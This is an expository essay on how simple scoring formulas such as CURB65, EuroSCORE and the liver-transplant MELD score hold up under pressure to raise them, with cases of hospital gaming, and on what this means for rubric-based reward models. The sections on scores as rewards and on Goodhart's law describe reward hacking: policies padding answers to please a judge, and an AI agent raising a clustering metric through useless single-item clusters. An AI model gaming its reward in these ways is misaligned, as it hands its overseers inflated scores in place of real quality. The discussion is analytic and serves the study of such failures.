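# Simple transparent scoring rules as reward models under optimization pressure

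## Simple scoring rules, reward models and scores that become targets

A scoring rule is a fixed, readable formula that turns a few inputs into a number, which someone then uses to predict an outcome or make a decision. Doctors, lenders, insurers and parole boards all use them. (Statisticians also speak of "proper scoring rules", which grade probability forecasts. Those are a different thing.)

CURB65 is a typical case. Hospital doctors use it to judge how ill an adult with pneumonia is. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, recommends it in its guideline *Pneumonia* (2025), to go alongside the doctor's own judgement. The patient gets one point for each of these:

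- confusion
- blood urea over 7 mmol per litre
- 30 breaths a minute or more
- low blood pressure (under 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic)
- age 65 or more

NICE's *Quality statement 1* puts the risk of death at under 3% for patients with 0 or 1 point, 3 to 15% for those with 2, and above 15% for those with 3 or more. A doctor can work out the score by hand. Other short formulas have greater consequences. One based mainly on blood tests ranks Americans waiting for a liver transplant, and AI developers now train language models on checklists that assign points.

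Simple scoring formulas have a good record of prediction, but mostly where nobody was trying to raise the score. Hospitals that earn more for high-scoring patients try to raise it, as do borrowers just under a lender's cutoff. Training a language model towards whatever scored best in effect does the same. This section examines how accurate formulas remain under this pressure, and what that implies for using short formulas to train AI systems. It starts with their good record, because the reasons for it show what could go wrong.

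### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed studies comparing expert judgement with a mechanical rule. He counted 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the passage along with Meehl's cautions. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. Meehl also knew little about how skilled the experts were, and some researchers had tested their equations on the same people they had used to set the weights, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is.

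The oldest of these studies used no weights. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable to success. Predictions of success were right 76% of the time for the tally, and 85% and 80% for the two prison psychiatrists whose figures Meehl gives. Predictions of failure were right 69% of the time for the tally, and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The tally covered every parolee, but the psychiatrists could leave out doubtful cases.

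In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) revisit evidence they reviewed in 1989 and list ten fields, from bankruptcy to heart attacks, in which formulas outperformed human judgement. Their opening case is again parole, this time in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects, and no rating correlated with any outcome at more than .06. Three facts from the file (type of offence, number of convictions, breaches of prison rules) reached .22, which they admit is also poor. They also note exceptions in medicine. In one study, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a severity score for intensive care. However, the specialist had information that the score lacked, and a later version of the score outperformed such judgement.

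The largest count of comparisons between formulas and experts comes from a meta-analysis of 136 studies. An early summary, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), reported that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the expert. A win required a margin about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% and found that they won substantially in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

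So "formulas beat experts" is a bit strong. They match or beat them, usually with less information and at lower cost.

### Why rough weights are nearly good enough

The weights in a scoring rule usually matter less than one would expect. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compared "proper" formulas, whose weights a statistician has fitted to past data, with "improper" ones, whose weights are chosen by hunch, drawn at random or all set equal.

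One comparison used a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college to predict how highly faculty would rate psychology students at the University of Oregon some years later. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the faculty ratings, though on only 23 students, because the committee had kept changing its scale. Fitted weights on the three inputs gave a correlation of .38 on new cases, and equal weights gave .48.

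| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades (judges from Illinois) | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades (judges from Oregon) | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .48 | .38 |

Experts contribute to a simple scoring rule by choosing the inputs and working out whether each one should raise or lower the score. Dawes cites a study of Hodgkin's disease in which doctors coded features of 193 patients' biopsies and then rated overall severity. The doctors knew which features to look for but combined them poorly, and their overall ratings had no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same codings was related to survival.

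Once every input points the same way, different weightings produce similar rankings. If two inputs, X and Y, are on a common scale and uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a covariance of 4 and a variance of 5 each, so they correlate at 4/5, or .80. If X and Y correlate at r, the two scores correlate at (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), which is .93 when r is .5 but only .50 when r is −.5. The argument therefore depends on the inputs not being negatively correlated, and selection can create a negative correlation. Among students admitted on the sum of grades and test scores, those with weak test scores tend to have strong grades. Dawes lists this negative relation among the problems of studying only the people a school has accepted.

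Adding inputs together also cancels noise. For k inputs on a common scale, the correlation between the equal-weight total and the outcome is the sum of the inputs' separate correlations with the outcome, divided by √(k + k(k − 1)r), where r is now the average correlation between inputs. If three inputs each correlate .30 with the outcome and .20 with one another, their total correlates .90/√4.2, or about .44, with the outcome.

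Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the data used to fit them. According to Dawes, they need 15 or 20 cases per input to do better than equal weights on new cases. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, gives a more extreme figure from finance, where an investor who optimises the weights would need about five centuries of data to reliably beat an equal split across 50 assets.

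A formula's last advantage is that it always gives the same answer to the same inputs. Researchers have built formulas that weight the inputs as an expert does on average, and found that these formulas usually predict better than the expert.

Weights still matter. In the neurosis and psychosis row, where there were 861 patients to fit them on, fitted weights did much better. Grove and Meehl also report that simple unweighted sums did somewhat worse than fitted formulas across their studies.

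### The condition behind the evidence

In nearly all of these studies, the people who recorded the inputs had little stake in the score. A prison clerk wrote down the number of earlier offences. In a Minnesota study of college grades, a clerk copied two numbers into an equation. The researcher usually calculated the score afterwards, and nobody's parole or pay depended on it. Students cared about their grades, but not about Dawes's total.

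Oregon later told applicants its screening formula and the chance of admission at each score. Dawes and colleagues present this as a matter of honesty, and mention that the university collected fewer application fees. Applicants who read the formula could do little to change their scores, because a grade average takes, by Dawes's estimate, three and a half years of behaviour to produce. A grade average therefore has a high *manipulation cost*, which is how hard it is for the scored party to move an input away from its natural value.

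Another of Dawes's formulas predicts a couple's happiness from how often they make love minus how often they fight. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love at least as often as they fought, while all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they made love. But one partner in each couple kept the count. If that partner had been paid according to the difference, they could have raised it by writing down false numbers.

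A score that stands in for an outcome is a *proxy*. *Gaming* is raising the score without a matching gain in the outcome. It requires only a gap between the two, not dishonesty. *Drift* is the loss of accuracy that occurs when nobody is targeting the formula but patients, borrowers or working practices change. Distinguishing gaming from drift requires a clear definition of accuracy, which has two parts.

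*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks cases. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. *Development and validation of a new scoring system for prognostic prediction* reports 0.672 for CURB65 in hospital patients aged 65 and over, and 0.809 for a new five-item score. Part of the reason for CURB65's lower value must be that every patient in that group gets its age point, so that point doesn't help rank them.

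A score can rank patients well and still be poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted rates don't match the observed ones. *New perspectives on community-acquired pneumonia in 388 406 patients* covers CRB-65, a version of the score without the blood test, in German hospitals. Death rates rose across the three risk classes, from 2.40% to 13.43% to 34.39%, so the score ranked the classes correctly. But the rate in the middle class (1 or 2 points) was above NICE's band of 1 to 10%. The German patients were all ill enough to be in hospital, which may account for the difference.

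That middle class also had a death rate of 12.09% in 2005 and 14.56% in 2006. We can't tell from the rates alone whether this was drift, but the increase is some evidence against inflated scores. If hospitals had begun to add points that patients did not deserve, healthier people would have moved into the higher classes and the death rate in each would have tended to fall.

### Scores as rewards

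*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring the outputs it tries. The model being trained, called the *policy*, assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question and draws one. A training step for a language model goes roughly as follows. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and a *reward model*, meaning anything that computes a score, scores each of them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers scoring above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If four answers score 2, 5, 5 and 8, the average is 5, so the last answer becomes more likely, the first becomes less likely, and the other two stay about as likely as before. This step is repeated with new questions many thousands of times.

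Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average reward r(x, y), where x is a question and y is an answer drawn from the policy. The quality of the answer affects training only through r.

The reward model is often a large neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and nobody can tell what it rewards by inspecting it. A *compact reward model* is instead a short, readable list of checks or features with stated weights. For open-ended answers, the list is usually a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria, and a second language model, the *judge*, decides whether the answer meets each one. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 2 for mentioning aspirin.

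The score also depends on how the points are combined. *Additive aggregation* sums them, as CURB65 does, so an answer that leaves out the ambulance can earn the same 5 points from the other two items. *Conjunctive aggregation* gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

Unlike Burgess's parolees, the policy writes the text that the judge grades, so it can change every input to the score. Some changes still take more effort than others. Adding a sentence that tells the reader to see a doctor takes almost none, while getting a diagnosis right requires knowing the answer. There is also far more *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard, and with how many tries, someone or something works to raise the score, than there was in Oregon, where each applicant had one set of grades.

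### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in the data tends to collapse once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law alone doesn't explain why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

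*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for luck. Suppose the proxy is M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Cases with a very high M tend to have both a high G and lucky noise, so their G is lower than M suggests. A lender who takes only the top 1% of applicants will find them somewhat less reliable than their scores suggest, because some scored that high only because a debt was missing from their file. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed with equal spread, then on average half of a case's lead over the mean score comes from G. Every imperfect proxy has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four types because the case with the highest score still has the highest expected G.

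Whether that reassurance holds depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are rare but not negligible, and the relation reverses among the top scores, where a higher M goes with a lower G. A reward with one big loophole seems closer to this case than to the case with normally distributed errors.

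In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pressure moves the score into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Lower blood pressure goes with fewer strokes over the ordinary range, but a clinic that kept lowering it would send patients into shock, and CURB65 counts low blood pressure as a danger sign. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the formula was a simplification, accurate only near the middle of the data, from cases where the world behaves differently at the extremes. The first kind applies directly to short formulas, and they name "overly parsimonious models" as one source of such errors in machine learning.

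*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments on a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent had to raise a measure of how coherent the clusters were, and found that it could do so just by making more and smaller ones. The deepest levels shrank to clusters of a single item, and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers capped the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even then, none of 15 runs met all three of their criteria at once, and they concluded that the criteria themselves caused the conflict, not the tuning.

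*Causal* Goodhart comes from mistaking correlation for causation. High blood urea is a sign of severe pneumonia, but lowering it with dialysis would not treat the pneumonia. Garrabrant's test is whether the problem goes away when one only selects cases that already have a good score, without changing the score. Here it does, because patients with naturally low urea really are at lower risk. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example in his original post, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives one. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training on it then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

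*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, if an insurer pays more for sicker patients, a hospital may record confusion in a man who has only just woken up. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version that works through incentives a cobra effect, after the supposed breeding of cobras in colonial India to collect a bounty on dead ones. Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original observation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out, on the grounds that the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate a reward on purpose, and warned that its results might not hold once models could do so.

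The four kinds often occur together and can be hard to tell apart. A policy that pads its answers to please a judge could be a case of causal or extremal Goodhart, or of adversarial Goodhart if we treat the policy as having aims. Distinguishing them is still useful because the remedies differ. For regressional error, Garrabrant suggests adding a second proxy with independent errors, then selecting on the first and estimating the true value from the second. This is the idea of a *held-out measure*, a measure of quality that the optimizer was not trained or rewarded on. For the extremal kind, he suggests stopping short of the highest scores, and for the causal kind, checking that the input causes the goal before trying to change the input.

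He offers little against the adversarial kind. One option is to keep the formula secret, which might work on employees. Another is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that an adversary has no chance to influence the result. He stresses that this is not a good plan, because it leads to the extremal problem. In his example, the fastest possible trip to Mars involves accelerations that no passenger would survive.

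## Heart-surgery risk scores: drift with and without gaming

Heart surgery offers an unusual chance to study drift and gaming separately, because surgeons have recorded much the same kinds of facts about their patients for decades and the outcome, death soon after the operation, is hard to dispute. In Europe, a widely used risk score lost accuracy largely because surgery improved. In New York, the state began publishing risk-adjusted death rates, and the facts recorded about patients changed within about two years.

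### How EuroSCORE works

EuroSCORE predicts the chance that an adult will die soon after heart surgery. Nashef, Roques and colleagues (1999) built it from the records of 13,302 patients, in *European system for cardiac operative risk evaluation (EuroSCORE)*. They used only risk factors that they judged objective, obtainable and "difficult to falsify", so they were already thinking about manipulation cost. Each point adds one percentage point to the predicted death rate. These are some of the 17 factors:

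| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 1 for every five years, or part of five years, over 60 |
| Female sex | 1 |
| Poor kidney function (blood creatinine above 200 µmol per litre) | 2 |
| Heart attack in the past 90 days | 2 |
| Weak pumping by the left side of the heart | 1 if moderate, 3 if severe |
| Earlier heart surgery | 3 |
| Emergency operation | 2 |
| Any operation other than bypass surgery alone | 2 |

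For example, a 72-year-old woman with poor kidney function might have bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries, a month after a heart attack. She would get 3 points for age, 1 for sex, 2 for her kidneys and 2 for the heart attack, so her predicted risk would be 8%.

The predictions were close at first. Among patients with 3 to 5 points, 3.0% died, compared with about 2.9% predicted. Among those with 6 or more, 11.2% died, also in line with the prediction. Only the lowest-scoring group had a noticeably lower death rate than predicted (0.8% against about 1.3%).

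A later version, the logistic EuroSCORE, uses the same factors but multiplies the odds of death for each one instead of adding points, so several serious problems in one patient compound. The additive version tended to underestimate the risk for such patients. Most research on how the score's accuracy changed over time uses the logistic version.

### Surgery improves and the predictions don't

In records of 317,292 heart operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011, the in-hospital death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the mean logistic EuroSCORE rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths, which should be 1, fell from 0.76 to 0.37, so by the end the score predicted about 2.7 deaths for each one that occurred. Yet its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

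Ranking survived because better surgery helped most kinds of patient. Suppose two patients have predicted risks of 5% and 20%, and better care cuts every risk by 60%. They now face 2% and 8%. Both predictions are far too high, but the second patient is still four times as likely to die, and the c-statistic depends only on the order. A single correction would fix both predictions. In a logistic formula, this means re-estimating the constant term, which sets the overall level of risk. Statisticians call this recalibration. (Ranking doesn't always hold up this well: the American liver transplant score has lost some of its ability to rank patients.)

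The real change was less uniform than in this example. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that the extra risk from urgent surgery had stayed fairly stable, but that a weakly pumping heart and surgery on the aorta in the chest had come to carry less risk than the fixed formula assumed. They concluded that such models need to be refitted periodically or have weights that update continuously.

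Falling death rates explain only part of the loss. If the mean score had stayed at 5.6%, the final ratio would have been 0.50, not 0.37. Some of the rise in scores was real, since the average patient was 2.6 years older by the end, and operations other than bypass surgery alone, which earn extra points, went from about a third of the total to about half. But scores also rose within age bands. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers UK patients from 2002 to 2016. Among those aged 70 to 79, the mean score rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while deaths fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Hospitals may have taken on harder cases. But they also had a reason to record risk factors more thoroughly or more generously, because the score was used to compare them, and averages alone can't rule out that they did so.

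Whatever its cause, the overprediction made the score a poor way to compare hospitals. With an average ratio of 0.37, a hospital with twice the normal death rate for its patients would have a ratio of 0.74 and still appear to do better than expected.

Nashef, Sharples and colleagues (2012) replaced the formula with EuroSCORE II, using data from 22,381 patients who had surgery in 43 countries over 12 weeks in 2010. Of these patients, 3.9% died, while the old additive score predicted 5.8% and the old logistic score predicted 7.6%. The new formula predicted 3.95% for a test group in which 4.18% died. Its c-statistic was 0.81, close to that of the original, so the main gain was in calibration.

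The replacement, EuroSCORE II, has also overpredicted deaths. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) covers 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods, while the c-statistic never fell below 0.82. Drift may not explain all of the overprediction, since Dutch hospitals may have been better than the international average from the start. EuroSCORE's developers expected that version II might go out of date, and *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a 2026 review, reports that EuroSCORE 3 now exists.

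### Do simpler models drift less?

The evidence is mixed on whether a short formula loses accuracy over time more slowly than a complex model. It might, because it relies on fewer chance patterns, which may not last.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 to predict which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital. They then tested the models on the next nine years of admissions. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but came to predict too much injury. The overprediction grew over time for the regression models, which are weighted formulas, but stayed small and stable for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

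The more complex models did better here, but this doesn't hold for every outcome. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis's thesis, also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, for which a regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

Benedetto, Sinha and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Can machine learning improve mortality prediction following cardiac surgery?*, using EuroSCORE's own 17 factors. They trained several models on heart operations in Bristol up to September 2011 and tested them on operations up to the end of 2017. A refitted logistic regression and a random forest ranked patients equally well, each with a c-statistic of 0.80. To measure drift, they split the test period in two and measured how badly the predictions fitted the deaths in each half. The misfit grew from 12.5 to 14.8 for the regression,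 from 15.5 to 19.7 for the random forest, and from 2.5 to 7.0 for a neural network.

They concluded that the regression drifted least, and its fit on this measure did change least between the two halves. But the neural network fitted best in both halves, and each half contained only about 100 deaths, so this is weak evidence for simplicity.

A larger set of 227,087 UK operations is more informative because it separates the effect of a model's complexity from that of its age. Recent local data mattered much more than complexity. Five models trained on operations from 2012 to 2016 were compared with the fixed EuroSCORE II on operations from 2017 to 2019. On a combined measure of ranking, calibration and usefulness, EuroSCORE II declined the least but scored far lower at both the start and the end of the period. By early 2019, the best model, built from decision trees, scored 0.716, a logistic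 regression trained on the same data scored 0.710, and EuroSCORE II scored about 0.46.

Newer work on clinical prediction hasn't settled the comparison. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while the predictions of tree-based models were somewhat too extreme. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of AI systems in clinical use, found that calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking did. These failures were more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients, so some drift starts with how staff enter and transmit the data.

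A short formula is easy to repair, though someone has to do it. Anyone can see which weight is out of date, and recalibrating the overall level means changing one number.

### New York publishes its death rates

In December 1990 the New York Department of Health began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery, and by 1992 it was releasing figures for individual surgeons. To be fair to those who took on sicker patients, it adjusted the rates for risk:

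risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths) × state average

New York predicted deaths with its own formula, which used many of the same kinds of input as EuroSCORE. The surgeon's hospital supplied those inputs. If 3% of a surgeon's patients die, and the predicted rate and state average are also 3%, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 3%. If the hospital then records enough extra risk factors to raise the prediction to 4%, the adjusted rate falls to 2.25% without any change in treatment.

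Recorded risk factors did rise, and very fast. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, compared the share of New York bypass patients with each condition in 1989 and 1991:

| Recorded condition | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina (chest pain at rest or getting worse) | 14.9% | 21.1% |

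Recorded kidney failure among surgical patients rose sevenfold in two years, too fast to reflect a real change in how common it was. Some of the increase in recorded illness was probably honest, since hospitals had little reason to write down every case of lung disease before the figures were used to judge them. Both honest and dishonest increases lowered the adjusted death rate without making any patient safer. Diagnosis codes at American health insurers have risen in a similar way where payment depends on them.

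In simulations on Dutch records using the logistic EuroSCORE, a poorly performing hospital could look average by falsely recording four risk factors. It had to make them 1.8 times as common if it added them to patients at random, but only 1.1 times as common if it added them to the patients who already had the highest scores. In the second case, for example, the recorded share of patients with a recent heart attack only had to rise from 7.9% to 8.6%.

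A hospital can gain more from a false entry for a high-risk patient because the logistic formula multiplies odds. A factor that doubles the odds of death raises one patient's predicted risk from 2% to about 4%, but another's from 30% to 46%. In the additive EuroSCORE, the same false entry would add the same few points to either patient. The cruder formula therefore limits what a hospital can gain from any one entry.

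### Did patients benefit?

Defenders of the report cards reply that fewer patients died. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the risk-adjusted death rate fell 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The unadjusted rate fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The adjusted rate fell more because the predicted death rate rose from 2.62% to 3.54%. So about half of the risk-adjusted improvement depended on patients being recorded as sicker.

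The remaining half could still be a real gain. A study of patients aged 65 and over, summarised in California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, found that New York's results improved significantly faster than the national average, and that in 1992 the state had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery in the country.

But a surgeon can also lower the death rate by turning away patients who are likely to die. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of report cards. The survey appears in *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003), the most thorough test of whether surgeons select patients this way. Risk adjustment should in principle remove the incentive, but surgeons can see differences between patients that the formula leaves out. For example, two patients may both count as diabetic when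 one is much sicker than the other.

Dranove and colleagues used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which introduced similar report cards in 1992, with changes in other states. They measured how sick each patient was by the cost of their hospital care in the year before. Surgeons could not alter this cost by filling in a report card form, so it works as a held-out measure of sickness.

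For bypass patients in the two states, the average earlier cost fell by 7% between 1990 and 1994, from $4,850 to $4,511. Elsewhere it barely moved. For all heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, it rose by 8% to 9% in both groups of states. Surgeons therefore seem to have been choosing healthier patients around the time New York's records showed sicker ones. The comparison is inexact, because Green and Wintfeld's figures cover only New York and end in 1991.

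As part of the reshuffling, sicker patients moved towards teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Bypass surgery became more common overall, but all of the extra operations went to heart attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Those who had been in hospital received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery with a balloon. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and second heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%.

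The same data also reproduced the improvement among bypass patients, with deaths within a year falling by about one percentage point. Among all heart attack patients, deaths within a year rose by 0.45 points on a base of 33%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall among bypass patients to surgeons choosing healthier people, and conclude that the report cards did harm overall.

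That conclusion has limits. Only 16% of older heart attack patients had bypass surgery in 1994, so the damage they report must come partly from wider changes in care that they could not observe. Their data stop within four years of the first report cards, and they accept that the long-run effects could be good. One possible benefit is that weak surgeons left. MDedge reports that Jha and Epstein studied New York data from 1989 to 2002 and found that surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to retire or stop practising. They found no sign that patients or insurers had moved to better-rated hospitals.

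It seems likely that bypass surgery in New York did become safer, but by much less than the 41% in the adjusted figures.

### What a monitor would see

Someone tracking only the ratio of observed to predicted deaths could not have distinguished England's experience from New York's. The ratio falls when surgery improves, because fewer people die, but it also falls when hospitals record more illness, because the formula then predicts more deaths. Distinguishing the two causes requires tracking the inputs and outcomes separately.

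| | Surgery improves | Hospitals record more risk factors | Surgeons avoid sicker patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among surgical patients | Fall | No change | Fall |
| Recorded risk factors | Steady or changing slowly | Jump | Steady or falling |
| Observed ÷ predicted deaths | Falls | Falls | Falls if the formula misses the difference |
| Sickness measured from other records | No change | No change | Falls among surgical patients |

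Control charts, which factories use to spot a machine going out of adjustment, can detect a jump in the inputs. In another simulation on Dutch data, charts of the monthly rates of 18 risk factors detected every case where a hospital had added risk factors to random patients, but only 44% of cases where it had added them to high-risk patients. A chart of the average predicted risk also detected all the cases involving high-risk patients.

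A jump doesn't prove gaming, however. In the Dutch EuroSCORE II data, the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54% in seven years, which raises predicted risk. But patients with little or no heart failure became more common, which lowers predicted risk, and hospitals trying to inflate their scores would probably not have recorded that change.

Comparing an input with something harder to change is useful. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates of changing sepsis severity and burden* compared recorded diagnoses with blood test results in nine years of hospital records. Over time, hospitals recorded acute kidney failure in a larger share of the patients whose blood tests showed it. The average change in creatinine among patients with the diagnosis also shrank, so the diagnosis had come to cover milder cases.

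No check of this kind would catch a surgeon who turns patients away, because every entry about the remaining patients can be accurate. The people harmed never had the operation, so they don't appear in the surgical records. Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm only because they followed everyone who had a heart attack.

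## Organ allocation: the liver score and the heart statuses

There are never enough donor livers and hearts, so transplant authorities rank the people waiting, mostly by how likely they are to die without a transplant. A transplant centre is therefore more likely to get an organ for a patient who looks sicker on paper, much as a surgeon in New York got a better published death rate if their patients looked sicker. Any patient who moves up the list pushes others down.

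In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating livers and hearts. Since 2002 it has ranked most liver patients with a formula that originally used three blood tests. Since 2018 it has ranked adult heart patients mainly by the treatment they are receiving. A centre can therefore raise a heart patient's priority by choosing a different treatment, whereas inflating a liver score usually requires falsifying something.

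### Liver priority before 2002

The old system sorted adults with chronic liver disease into a few urgency groups and ordered patients within each group partly by waiting time. Much of the sorting relied on the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which gives one to three points for each of five signs. Three come from blood tests: bilirubin (a yellow waste product that a healthy liver clears), albumin (a protein that the liver makes) and clotting time. Doctors judge the other two, fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure, at the bedside, where they can easily disagree about whether fluid is "slight" or "moderate".

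A patient also had to be in intensive care to reach the most urgent group for chronic disease. Hospitals decide who goes into intensive care, so a hospital could raise a patient's priority by moving them there. In 2003 the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that its Chicago hospital had done this with patients who didn't need intensive care.

One lawsuit is weak evidence of how common the practice was. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, found that the use of intensive care among liver patients fell once it stopped counting towards priority, and fell most in areas where several centres competed for the same organs. He found no evidence that a change in the patients' health explained the fall. This is fairly good evidence that some centres had been using intensive care to gain priority.

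### The MELD formula

MELD, short for Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, replaced these groups in February 2002:

MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Laboratories report both creatinine and bilirubin in milligrams per decilitre. INR measures how slowly the blood clots and is about 1 in a healthy person. The rules raise any value below 1 to 1, so that no result can subtract points, and they cap creatinine at 4.0. Every patient's score includes the constant 6.43, so it doesn't affect the order of the list.

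A patient with a creatinine of 1.0, a bilirubin of 3.0 and an INR of 1.5 has a total of 0 + 4.15 + 4.54 + 6.43 = 15.1, which rounds to a MELD score of 15.

MELD ranked patients by their risk of dying within three months more accurately than Child-Turcotte-Pugh, the score it replaced. Wiesner and colleagues (2003), in *Model for end-stage liver disease (MELD) and allocation of donor livers*, tested both scores on 3,437 people who were on the American waiting list before the change. MELD had a c-statistic of 0.83, against 0.76 for Child-Turcotte-Pugh. About 6% of patients with a MELD score from 10 to 19 died within three months, compared with about 20% of those with a score from 20 to 29.

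Small amounts of tampering also do little to inflate MELD. Because of the logarithms, doubling the bilirubin adds 2.6 points whatever the starting value. Sending samples to a laboratory whose INR readings ran 10% high would add about one point.

The score's weak input is creatinine. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can have a low reading just after a session. To correct for this, the rules set creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. The correction makes medical sense, but it replaces a laboratory measurement with a statement from the hospital. If a hospital falsely reports two sessions for the patient above, the creatinine term rises from 0 to 9.57 × ln 4, or 13.3 points, and the score goes from 15 to 28.

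The other inputs would have to change enormously to have the same effect:

| Way to add 13.3 points | Change needed for this patient |
|---|---|
| Raise bilirubin | From 3.0 to about 100 |
| Raise INR | From 1.5 to about 4.9 |
| Raise creatinine | From 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Report dialysis | Two sessions in a week |

A bilirubin of 100 is far beyond what doctors see even in very severe liver failure. Falsely reporting dialysis takes almost no effort, and it raises the score most for patients whose kidneys work well. A patient who already has a creatinine of 2.0 would gain only 6.6 points from it.

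### The German transplant scandal

Germany, which shares organs with its neighbours through the Eurotransplant network, adopted MELD in December 2006. Hospitals sent in each patient's blood values and stated whether the patient was on dialysis. Eurotransplant had no routine way to check these statements.

In July 2012, German newspapers reported that doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen had submitted false data to get livers for their patients sooner. Similar reports about other hospitals followed, and the hospital in Leipzig itself found that doctors had falsely reported dozens of patients as being on dialysis.

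A joint commission of the German Medical Association, the hospitals and the health insurers then reviewed the 2010 and 2011 records of all the country's liver transplant programmes. It found serious breaches at four of the 24: Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and the Rechts der Isar hospital in Munich. Göttingen and Leipzig had more than 70 cases each. False reports of dialysis were common, but some cases involved other rules, such as the requirement that patients with alcohol-related liver disease stop drinking for six months before joining the list.

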